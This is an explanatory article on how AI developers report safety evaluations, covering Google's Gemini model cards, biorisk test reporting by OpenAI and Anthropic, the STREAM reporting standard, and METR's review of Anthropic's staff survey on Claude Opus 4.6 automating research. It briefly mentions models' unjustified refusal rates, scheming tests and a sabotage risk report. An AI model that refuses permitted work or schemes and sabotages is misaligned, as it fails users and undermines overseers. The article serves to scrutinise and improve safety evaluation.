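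The refusal test in the Gemini 3 cards is easy to misread. In the 2.5 Flash card, Google reported a test of following instructions, on which a higher score was better. In the 3 Pro card, Google replaced it with a test of "unjustified refusals", on which a higher score is worse, and the new model's score went up by 3.7 points. A footnote still explains how to read the instruction score, which is no longer in the table. The summary describes the result as "keeping unjustified refusals low", but readers can't tell whether the rate was low because the card doesn't give it. Google fixed part of the problem in the 3.6 Flash card by printing "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" beside each result.

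Google's cards for 3 Pro and 3.6 Flash also leave out details it gave for 2.5 Flash. Google no longer describes what kind of content its reviewers found, and writes only that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. It also no longer lists assurance evaluations with held-out prompts. Instead, it reports on manual red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) by specialists outside the development team, who found "similar or improved" safety in both models. Google may still hold prompts back, but readers can't tell from the newer cards.

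Google also treats good and bad results differently. It calls many of the regressions "non-egregious" and describes a manual review of the losses, but it describes no such review of the gains. If the grader makes enough mistakes to account for a 3.1-point increase, its mistakes could also account for part of a 10.4-point decrease.

### Replacing a test without losing the series

Google has good reason to update its tests. When a test is saturated, meaning nearly every model gets nearly full marks, violations are so rare that comparing models takes many prompts. Reliably telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take about 4,700 prompts per model. If the same two models failed 20% and 10% of the time on harder prompts, about 200 would be enough. Anthropic replaced some of its safeguard tests for the same reason.

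The cost is that results from before and after the change no longer fit together. Take three successive models, A, B and C, and a developer that switches to a harder test after releasing B:

| Model | Violations on the old test | Violations on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% |
| B | 6% | 27% |
| C | Not run | 22% |

If the developer publishes only changes, readers learn that B improved on A by 4 points and that C improved on B by 5. C is only 6 points better than A on the new test, but readers might add the two changes and conclude that it is 9 points better. Publishing B's score on both tests would at least show that the new test is much harder, and publishing A's score on the new test as well would let readers compare A and C directly.

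To keep results comparable, the developer therefore needs to run the old and new tests side by side once each time the test changes, on both the latest model and an old reference model. Adding a fixed amount to the old scores wouldn't work, because a harder test can affect some models more than others. In the example, the switch adds 18 points to A's rate and 21 to B's.

Google probably has most of these numbers already. To report how 3 Flash compared with 2.5 Flash on the updated tests, it would have needed results for both models. In June, it had also scored 2.5 Flash on an earlier version of the tests. If Google published both rates for 2.5 Flash, readers could see how much changing the tests had shifted the model's score, assuming the same version of the model was tested both times. This would reveal no prompts and require no extra testing.

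For cybersecurity, Google did publish old and new results together. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind reports that the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of its test, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The first version therefore leaves little room to measure further improvement, while the second leaves plenty. Readers can also use the raw counts to work out the uncertainty. If the 13 challenges are a fair sample of similar ones, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%. A test can thus also be too hard to be informative, and readers learn more from the two versions together than from either alone.

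A developer can keep results comparable across models by using the same test and the same grader. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test from the earlier Grok 4 card, an internal set of single requests in several languages that violate xAI's policy. A separate model judges whether Grok helped or refused. But an old test gets easier as developers learn how to score well on it, and a test made up only of forbidden requests can't detect a model that refuses too much.

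Changing the scoring rule between models makes their scores incomparable, just as changing the questions does. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* uses a strict rule for models that classify text according to written safety policies. OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts a result as accurate only if the model gets the right answer under every one.

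Suppose there are ten policies and a model judges each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would get all ten right for about 90% of the texts, and a model that was right 98% of the time would do so for about 82%. If a developer switched from scoring each policy separately to this stricter rule between two cards, the first model's score would fall by about 9 points even if the model hadn't changed. The gap between the two models would also look far larger, but it would be no stronger as evidence, because the strict rule reduces ten judgements about each text to one.

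OpenAI avoids this problem by scoring older models under the same rule, so readers know that a change of test didn't produce the difference in scores. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than both the gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. OpenAI found this result surprising. Because the test is internal, readers can't check the labels it treats as correct.

The source of the harder questions also matters. A developer might take them from real conversations that its current model handled badly, which would favor the next model. If two equally safe models each fail in 5% of conversations and share half of those failures, a test built from the old model's failures would show the old model failing every time and the new one failing half the time. The developer could report that violations had fallen by half when nothing had improved. Running the old model again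 on the same conversations would remove only the failures that were due to chance. It would be fairer to choose conversations without looking at which model had failed, or to collect failures from both.

### Safety claims that rest on another model's card

Google also uses comparisons with other models to rule out severe risks. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and machine-learning research. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reasoned that Flash was unlikely to reach any of the levels because Pro hadn't reached them and Flash was less capable. The argument is sensible if the tests of Pro were good and Flash is weaker in the relevant areas.

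By July 2026 that second condition was harder to meet. Google again relied on a Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to argue that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level. But in the same card it reports that 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, while 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

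Google acknowledges that 3.6 Flash excels at coding and at working as an agent, but writes that its assessments found no "material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers. It ran additional tests only for cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had already reached an alert threshold. Google's conclusion could be right, since the 3 Pro card didn't use MLE-Bench for the relevant threshold, and 3 Pro scored far below the alert level on the test it did use. But the 3.6 Flash card gives no result from the relevant assessment, and a 21-point gain in machine-learning engineering warrants one.

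The argument for 2.5 Flash also depended on the 2.5 Pro card, which was published late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it had committed to publishing information about its models' abilities, limitations and risk assessments.

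During those weeks, the public had only Google's statement that the tests had taken place. Google could have issued the same statement after excellent results or after mediocre ones that it considered good enough for release, so the statement was almost no evidence of how good the results were.

The card appeared on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, found it "meager" and doubted that Google had finished testing before the release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in CryptoRank's *Google's AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report*, argued that the card was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its promises. The card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project was at least glad that Google had published something.

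That first version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The 9 May version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), no longer included this promise in its introduction. Google seems to have put the results in the card instead, because by June it was citing the 2.5 Pro card for its finding that the model hadn't reached any critical level. Outsiders eventually got a document to examine, but people had been using the model for weeks by then.

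Google was quicker with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced its general release on 13 October 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists its card under the same date. That month Google DeepMind also produced the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

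## Chemical and biological risk tests scored against a reporting standard

Google's argument about its Flash models depends on its verdict on the Pro models behind them. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' safety work, argued that verdicts of this kind usually lack support. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and deals mainly with whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman writes that developers mostly don't say what score would have counted as dangerous, so readers can't see how the published scores lead to the conclusion. He adds that developers often do a poor job of elicitation, so the scores understate what the models can do, by an amount that outsiders can't estimate.

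Each gap makes the other worse. If a model scores 50% and the developer has said that 60% would be alarming, a reader can at least ask whether better prompts and tools would add 10 points. Without a stated limit, the reader couldn't tell whether the developer would consider the result alarming, even knowing exactly how many points they would add.

### OpenAI's tests of o3

Stein-Perlman's first example is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold that a model crosses if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company concludes that o3 did not reach it, and gives results from four biology tests:

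| Test | Human comparison | How o3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None in the text | Above 20% in every category without refusal training; OpenAI says the test is nearing saturation |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Average of 40% | Above it, as was the older GPT-4o |
| 108 short-answer questions on faulty lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, except that one version beat the median |
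| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman says o3 did well on the first test and matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. This overstates the ProtocolQA result, because the only version of o3 that beat the median expert had web access and no refusal training, and no version reached the consensus score. On the last test, o3 beat most individual experts but not experts who worked out an answer together.

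The complaint still holds after this correction, because OpenAI writes that its models are "on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way but doesn't say which results put them just short of it. If the ProtocolQA result kept o3 below High, OpenAI could have said so and given the score that would have led it to rate the model High. Beating the human average on the virology questions can't have been enough for that rating, since GPT-4o had already done so.

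A later release made the link between scores and verdicts look even weaker. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, performed much like o3 on the company's dangerous-capability tests. Yet OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, unlike o3, as possibly dangerous in biology. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as more caution or evidence from elsewhere, but nobody could have predicted both verdicts from the scores.

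Stein-Perlman also writes that o3's results "seem to suggest" dangerous abilities, which is a stronger claim than the tests support. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight developers' biological tests and concluded that a low score is a good sign while a high one is ambiguous. A test used to rule out an ability should be easier than the real task. Suppose a model that could really help a novice passes such a test 95% of the time, and a model that couldn't passes 60% of the time. A fail then favours "harmless" by 8 to 1 (40% against 5%), but a pass favours "dangerous" by only about 1.6 to 1. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, the test is saturated and neither result is evidence either way. On this reading, o3's scores did not settle whether it has dangerous abilities, which is still a problem for a developer that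 reports an answer.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic explained its reasoning better for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its main model of early 2025. Its safety policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card*, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from that level, although it was starting to match or beat people on several automated biology tests.

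The main reason was a pair of controlled trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In one uplift study, which compared people who had the model with people who didn't, novices with the model did somewhat better, but no participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures. These trials are closer to the real task than a multiple-choice test, and a reader can tell what sort of result would have changed the conclusion.

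However, readers can't check how close the model came. Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results in this area too sensitive to publish, so it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers instead. This is the closest the card comes to answering Stein-Perlman's complaint. Withholding results is reasonable when they would show an attacker which steps a model is good at, but the case for withholding a threshold is less convincing. The public also can't tell whether the testers agreed with the assessment.

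Stein-Perlman found a worse problem when comparing this card with the next one. Anthropic had written that 3.7 Sonnet saturated the company's version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling anything out. Three months later, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 card that its new models were below the LAB-Bench threshold. It did not repeat the warning, even though a test that is too easy for one model is also uninformative for a stronger one.

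Publishing a threshold doesn't help much if readers can't interpret it. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over people with only internet access would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean scoring 125%. The threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

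The evidence on elicitation comes mostly from other fields. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier reported 0.51 for the predecessor. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation caused Anthropic's lower score, but allows that there may have been a good reason for it.

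In a more extreme case, other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, as Meta had concluded, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

Allowing more attempts can also raise scores substantially. A model that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). When Google DeepMind recalculated the result of its one AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

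Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, and none of them involves biology. Tools and second tries have less room to help on a multiple-choice question than on a long programming task, so multiple-choice scores may understate capability by less. But web access alone added 7 points to o3's score on the practical know-how test, so there is still some understatement. OpenAI acknowledges in the o3 card that its results are lower bounds, but a lower bound can't rule out a higher level of capability.

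### From "it can't" to "we stop it"

By late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic was the first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. It describes that decision as precautionary, because improving test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

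This answers part of the critique, because a developer that assumes its model has dangerous abilities no longer needs a biology test to show that it lacks them. The developer instead needs evidence that its filters and security work. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, and that Google DeepMind had published almost none.

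Anthropic said in May that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds, often adding that it was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman notes that a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be unsafe.

Tests of written knowledge no longer provide much reassurance about leading models. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models exceeded every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed question sets.

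In a comment under the original post, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results have much effect on what companies do, and suggested that they might not help governments much either. Another commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory or continuous learning that real projects do. That is a fair argument, but readers need the developer to make it.

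### What STREAM asks for

In August 2025, eight researchers proposed a fix for the missing information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. They work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, or independently, and took comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. STREAM is voluntary, unlike the disclosure duties in some recent laws. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories:

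| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, which scores would rule the ability in or out, an example question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, how graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
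| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human test-takers were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, time allowed for review, disagreements |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the six on human and automated graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests.

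Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For the criterion on ruling an ability out, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence either way. The further requirement is to give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and say whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. A report gets zero if it misses any part of the minimum, half a point if it meets the whole minimum, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirement.

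McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it gets less than full credit on any applicable criterion. They count only information in the report itself, so if a test's creators published expert scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for those scores unless its report repeats them.

Developers can withhold sensitive details in two ways. They can black out parts of the example question, such as the name of a virus, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. They can give other details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included sharing the information but not the statement, which is the part that helps the public.

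The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would keep more out of public view than STREAM would. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. High-level findings and study limitations can be public, fully specified threat models and in-depth methods are for trusted networks, and private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses stay private. This partly conflicts with STREAM, which asks for a public description of the attacker and detailed elicitation methods. A developer could satisfy both by publishing a general description and having a trusted outsider confirm the rest.

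### Three reports against the standard

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, used it to grade the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports predate the standard, so the study measures what developers chose to report, not whether they followed it.

Two of the three researchers graded most tests independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one person did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements, by vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The researchers excluded uplift trials and red teaming, which STREAM doesn't yet cover.

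| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Short-answer ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

These counts overstate how well the reports did, because a half point counts as much as a full one. They also can't be used to rank the companies, since some are best results and others are only examples. But even on its best tests, Google met about a quarter of the applicable criteria, while OpenAI and Anthropic were able to meet about half.

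The developers' reports had different gaps. Of the 23 criteria (alternative criteria for graders and baselines seem to be counted together), 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met fully. Google gave confidence intervals on its virology test but no human scores, while the other two developers did the reverse. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by adopting its competitors' practices.

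No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had already complained about the last two, and the criterion-by-criterion scoring confirms those complaints. Reed and colleagues add that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, but only internally. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how they combine into a verdict.

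The study also shows that leaving out a comparison can hide reasons to doubt a safety claim. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. These results make Google's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous abilities in this area look doubtful.

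The format of OpenAI's virology test hid o3's improvement over the older o1. Both models scored 59% when they had to pick the one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later recommended asking models to select every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation because it came out after the system card.

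Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers don't know whether the questions call for facts or for planning. With so few questions, a score of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 points either way.

Three reports from one spring are a small sample. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they urged others to repeat the exercise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) uses different criteria, so it can't show whether STREAM scores have risen. It praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in tests of AI research and scheming, but recommends that the company replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

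### A rule-out claim rewritten

A typical claim, made without supporting detail, reads, "Our internal evaluations indicate that the model cannot meaningfully help novices create biological weapons." The version below reports a multiple-choice test and is meant to earn full credit under the reporting standard. All the details are invented.

| Category | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | "We are concerned about small groups with undergraduate biology training trying to make a known virus. Failed experiments are a major obstacle for them, so we tested whether the model can explain such failures. The test can't measure manual skill. Before running it, we decided that a score below 50% would be strong evidence against this ability, because graduates do better than that. A higher score would require further tests. In a typical question, [virus] stops growing after [step], and the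 model picks one of five causes. Correct answer: [removed]." |
| Construction and scoring | "We used all 240 questions, with one point for each correct answer. Four virologists from an outside firm wrote them. Two others checked the answers and removed 11 disputed questions beforehand." |
| Elicitation | "We tested the released model and a copy without refusal training or filters. The copy refused nothing, so we tried no jailbreaks. We report the copy's scores, which were higher. A government AI institute saw our prompts, settings and computing limits, and confirms in the attached statement that our elicitation was thorough." |
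| Model performance | "Over ten runs, the model averaged 41% without web search (95% confidence interval 35% to 47%) and 46% with it (40% to 52%). We report averages because each question has one right answer." |
| Baseline | "We recruited 24 biology graduates through university notices. They averaged 58% (53% to 63%) on the same questions, with web access but no AI, over two days. We paid bonuses for high scores, and they spent about three minutes per question." |
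| Interpretation | "We conclude that the model stays below our threshold and needs no extra safeguards. This test was our main evidence; expert red teaming agreed. A score of 50% in either condition would have changed our conclusion, as we told the institute in advance. We expect better tools to add about 5 points within six months, and our next model may cross the limit. The team had two weeks to review the results. One member wanted a harder test first, and we told the chief executive before release." |

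These details show a weakness that the claim alone hides, without giving away a usable question. The graduates had web access, so the fair comparison is with the model's 46%, and the interval around that figure extends past the 50% limit. The developer's own forecast would also put the model over the limit within six months. Bringing the top of the interval down to 50% would take about 600 questions. A reader might reasonably decide that the model needs the extra safeguards after all.

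### What full marks leave unproved

The rewritten claim could get full marks and still be wrong, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade only reporting. They warn against using it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A badly designed test can score perfectly if the developer describes it well enough for readers to notice the flaws.

No one reruns the test, either. The outside statement covers the details that the developer withheld, but readers still have to take the developer's word for the rest of the numbers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting format, at least shows readers whether a score came from the developer or a third party.

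Developers lose no points for selective reporting, because reviewers grade only the tests that appear in the report. Under STREAM, developers should also report other important evidence behind their conclusion, such as red teaming or a staff survey, but reviewers can't tell what has been left out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with conditional requirements, since outsiders often can't tell whether the conditions were met.

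Sceptics quoted by Ho and Berg argue that making a weapon takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which written questions barely measure. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, plans a working group on biological tests. Before inferring a change in risk, it wants evidence that the measured ability would remove or weaken a real obstacle for a particular attacker, or make the harm more severe. The group will also define what developers must report for others to reproduce a result.

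Uplift trials come closer to that kind of evidence, and Anthropic relied on them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. STREAM's first version offers only preliminary advice on reporting them. Under that version, Anthropic would get no credit for the trials that best supported its conclusion, but would be graded in detail on question sets that were already becoming too easy for the model.

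## The staff survey behind a claim about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research became too easy, much as the biology questions had. By February 2026, most of the research tests could no longer rule out that a new model could replace a researcher, so Anthropic surveyed some of its staff instead. It relied mainly on their answers to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, the independent evaluator, later saw the questions, so readers can compare Anthropic's summary of the unpublished survey with what it contained.

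### From saturated tests to a survey

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under a safety policy with a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic tested for this with two internal suites of research tasks. In the first, Opus 4.6 passed the cutoff on most tasks. On one task, which was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, its best result was a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. In the second suite, Anthropic was confident that any model scoring below 0.6 fell short of the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 and its predecessor had scored 0.604, so this suite could not rule out that either model had crossed the threshold.

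Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, but expected a model at the threshold to get many yeses from most parts of the company.

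Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that this evidence was weak, calling its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Anthropic wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so a wrong answer would have changed little about the safeguards for this model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still responded "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6* to the decision to go ahead on the basis of an employee survey.

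Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also published in February, used the survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is "very low" because Opus 4.6 isn't capable enough. It reduced the system card's warning to a remark that it was harder to rule out that Opus 4.6 met the entry-level standard than it had been for past models.

The report lists five sources of evidence. Two are the saturated suites. The third is a set of 45 hard software problems, of which the model solved about 21, but Anthropic uses that test for a lower threshold. The fourth is an estimate that AI progress had been fairly steady over the past year, in which Anthropic had "low confidence". The fifth is the survey. The report describes several of its findings, but gives the result on the threshold itself in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the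 threshold as defined."

### Five people who first answered otherwise

METR began its official review in March 2026. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of how the company had followed up with participants, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from monitoring the pace of research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out in May.

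At first, only 11 of the 16 participants said that replacing an entry-level researcher was unlikely. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, those five answers would be compatible with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of the staff thinking that replacement was likely or already possible.

Anthropic then contacted all five, which was reasonable because several had given other answers that didn't fit. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

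Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers, which could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. If five of the sixteen people misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the other eleven might have done so too. Part of Anthropic's explanation helps here, because someone who answered "unlikely" with an easier threshold in mind would give the same answer about the real one. But this doesn't cover people who had some other threshold in mind, or who might have become more optimistic on reflection.

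METR also points out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case and rated the problem as minor.

One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a no. METR writes that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

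The sentence in the risk report was about every participant, so Anthropic needed all sixteen answers to write it, and one was missing. That answer would hardly have changed the numbers, since even a yes would have been only one in sixteen. The detailed account in the system card may still be accurate, because someone who is "answering something different" has arguably been forecasting a different threshold. But Anthropic was wrong to treat this as evidence of what the person thought about the actual threshold.

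### Sixteen answers of "below 50%"

METR saw a more serious problem in the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. If all sixteen people choose this answer, their average estimate could be anything from zero to just under 50%.

The sixteen answers are opinions about a single question. Each shows only that one person's estimate is below 50%, so together they leave the same range as one answer does. Sixteen separate failed attempts at the job by the model would be stronger evidence than one.

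Suppose everyone at one company thinks there is a 2% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, while everyone at another thinks there is a 40% chance. Both companies would get the same survey result, 0 out of 16. "Very low" might be a fair description of a 2% chance that the threshold is within reach, but not of a 40% chance.

METR suggests adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. With percentages, Anthropic could also have reported the highest estimate, which matters because one well-informed person who sees a 30% chance may be a better guide than fifteen who have barely used the model.

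The small sample adds some uncertainty, which METR rated as a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and none of them had ever said yes, up to about 17% of the technical staff could still disagree (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). A larger survey would narrow that range, but if it offered the same options, even a thousand answers of "below 50%" wouldn't show that the chance was very low.

### A survey that announced its purpose

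The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level above the one under which Anthropic released the model. At the start of the form, participants read that their answers were one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in ASL-4". The main question was in a table with a label about abilities that an entry-level researcher would have but "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

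METR thinks the survey's title and opening may have made participants somewhat more likely to give answers that rule out ASL-4, though it doesn't object to telling people what a survey is for. The label is worse because it gives participants the expected answer before they give their own. METR rated the framing as a minor issue too, and nobody knows how much it mattered. Anthropic could have tested this by giving half of the participants a neutral version, but with eight people in each group, the test would have detected only a very large effect.

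The question also asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in the risk report. Without it, the result sounds as if staff had ruled out anything that three months of work could achieve. The difference matters because Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic also notes in the system card that some participants thought the model could already do the job with "sufficiently powerful" scaffolding and tools.

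A better questionnaire would still depend on whether staff can judge such things. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and doubts that people are well calibrated about it. It is especially sceptical when people who haven't used a model much guess the most it could do with better tools. Anthropic widened the survey beyond heavy users, which probably brought in more such people. Some participants had used earlier versions of Opus 4.6 instead of the final one.

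In METR's best-known trial, developers overestimated how much AI was helping them. That kind of error would make a model look more capable, so it wouldn't lead too many people to answer "unlikely", but it is still a reason to give everyone's answers less weight.

Participants estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic describes these figures as more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users. It says the samples differ, but readers can't tell whether the estimates fell because the new model helps less than expected or because the wider sample included lighter users.

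### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but not that the risk report had shown it. The review grades the main steps of the argument separately:

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
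| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

The second row is marked "uncertain" because a model might be dangerous without fully automating research. METR gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. AI progress could then speed up enormously without the model ever replacing a whole researcher. At least half of the survey participants thought Opus 4.6 had already doubled their productivity. METR has little faith in such estimates, but Anthropic can't easily rely on the survey for one question and ignore it for the other.

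Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated no later than other dangerous kinds of research, which would mean that a model that can't automate AI research can't automate the others. METR thinks this is probably right but wants to see an argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in each field.

METR writes that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original risk report. It changed its mind because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

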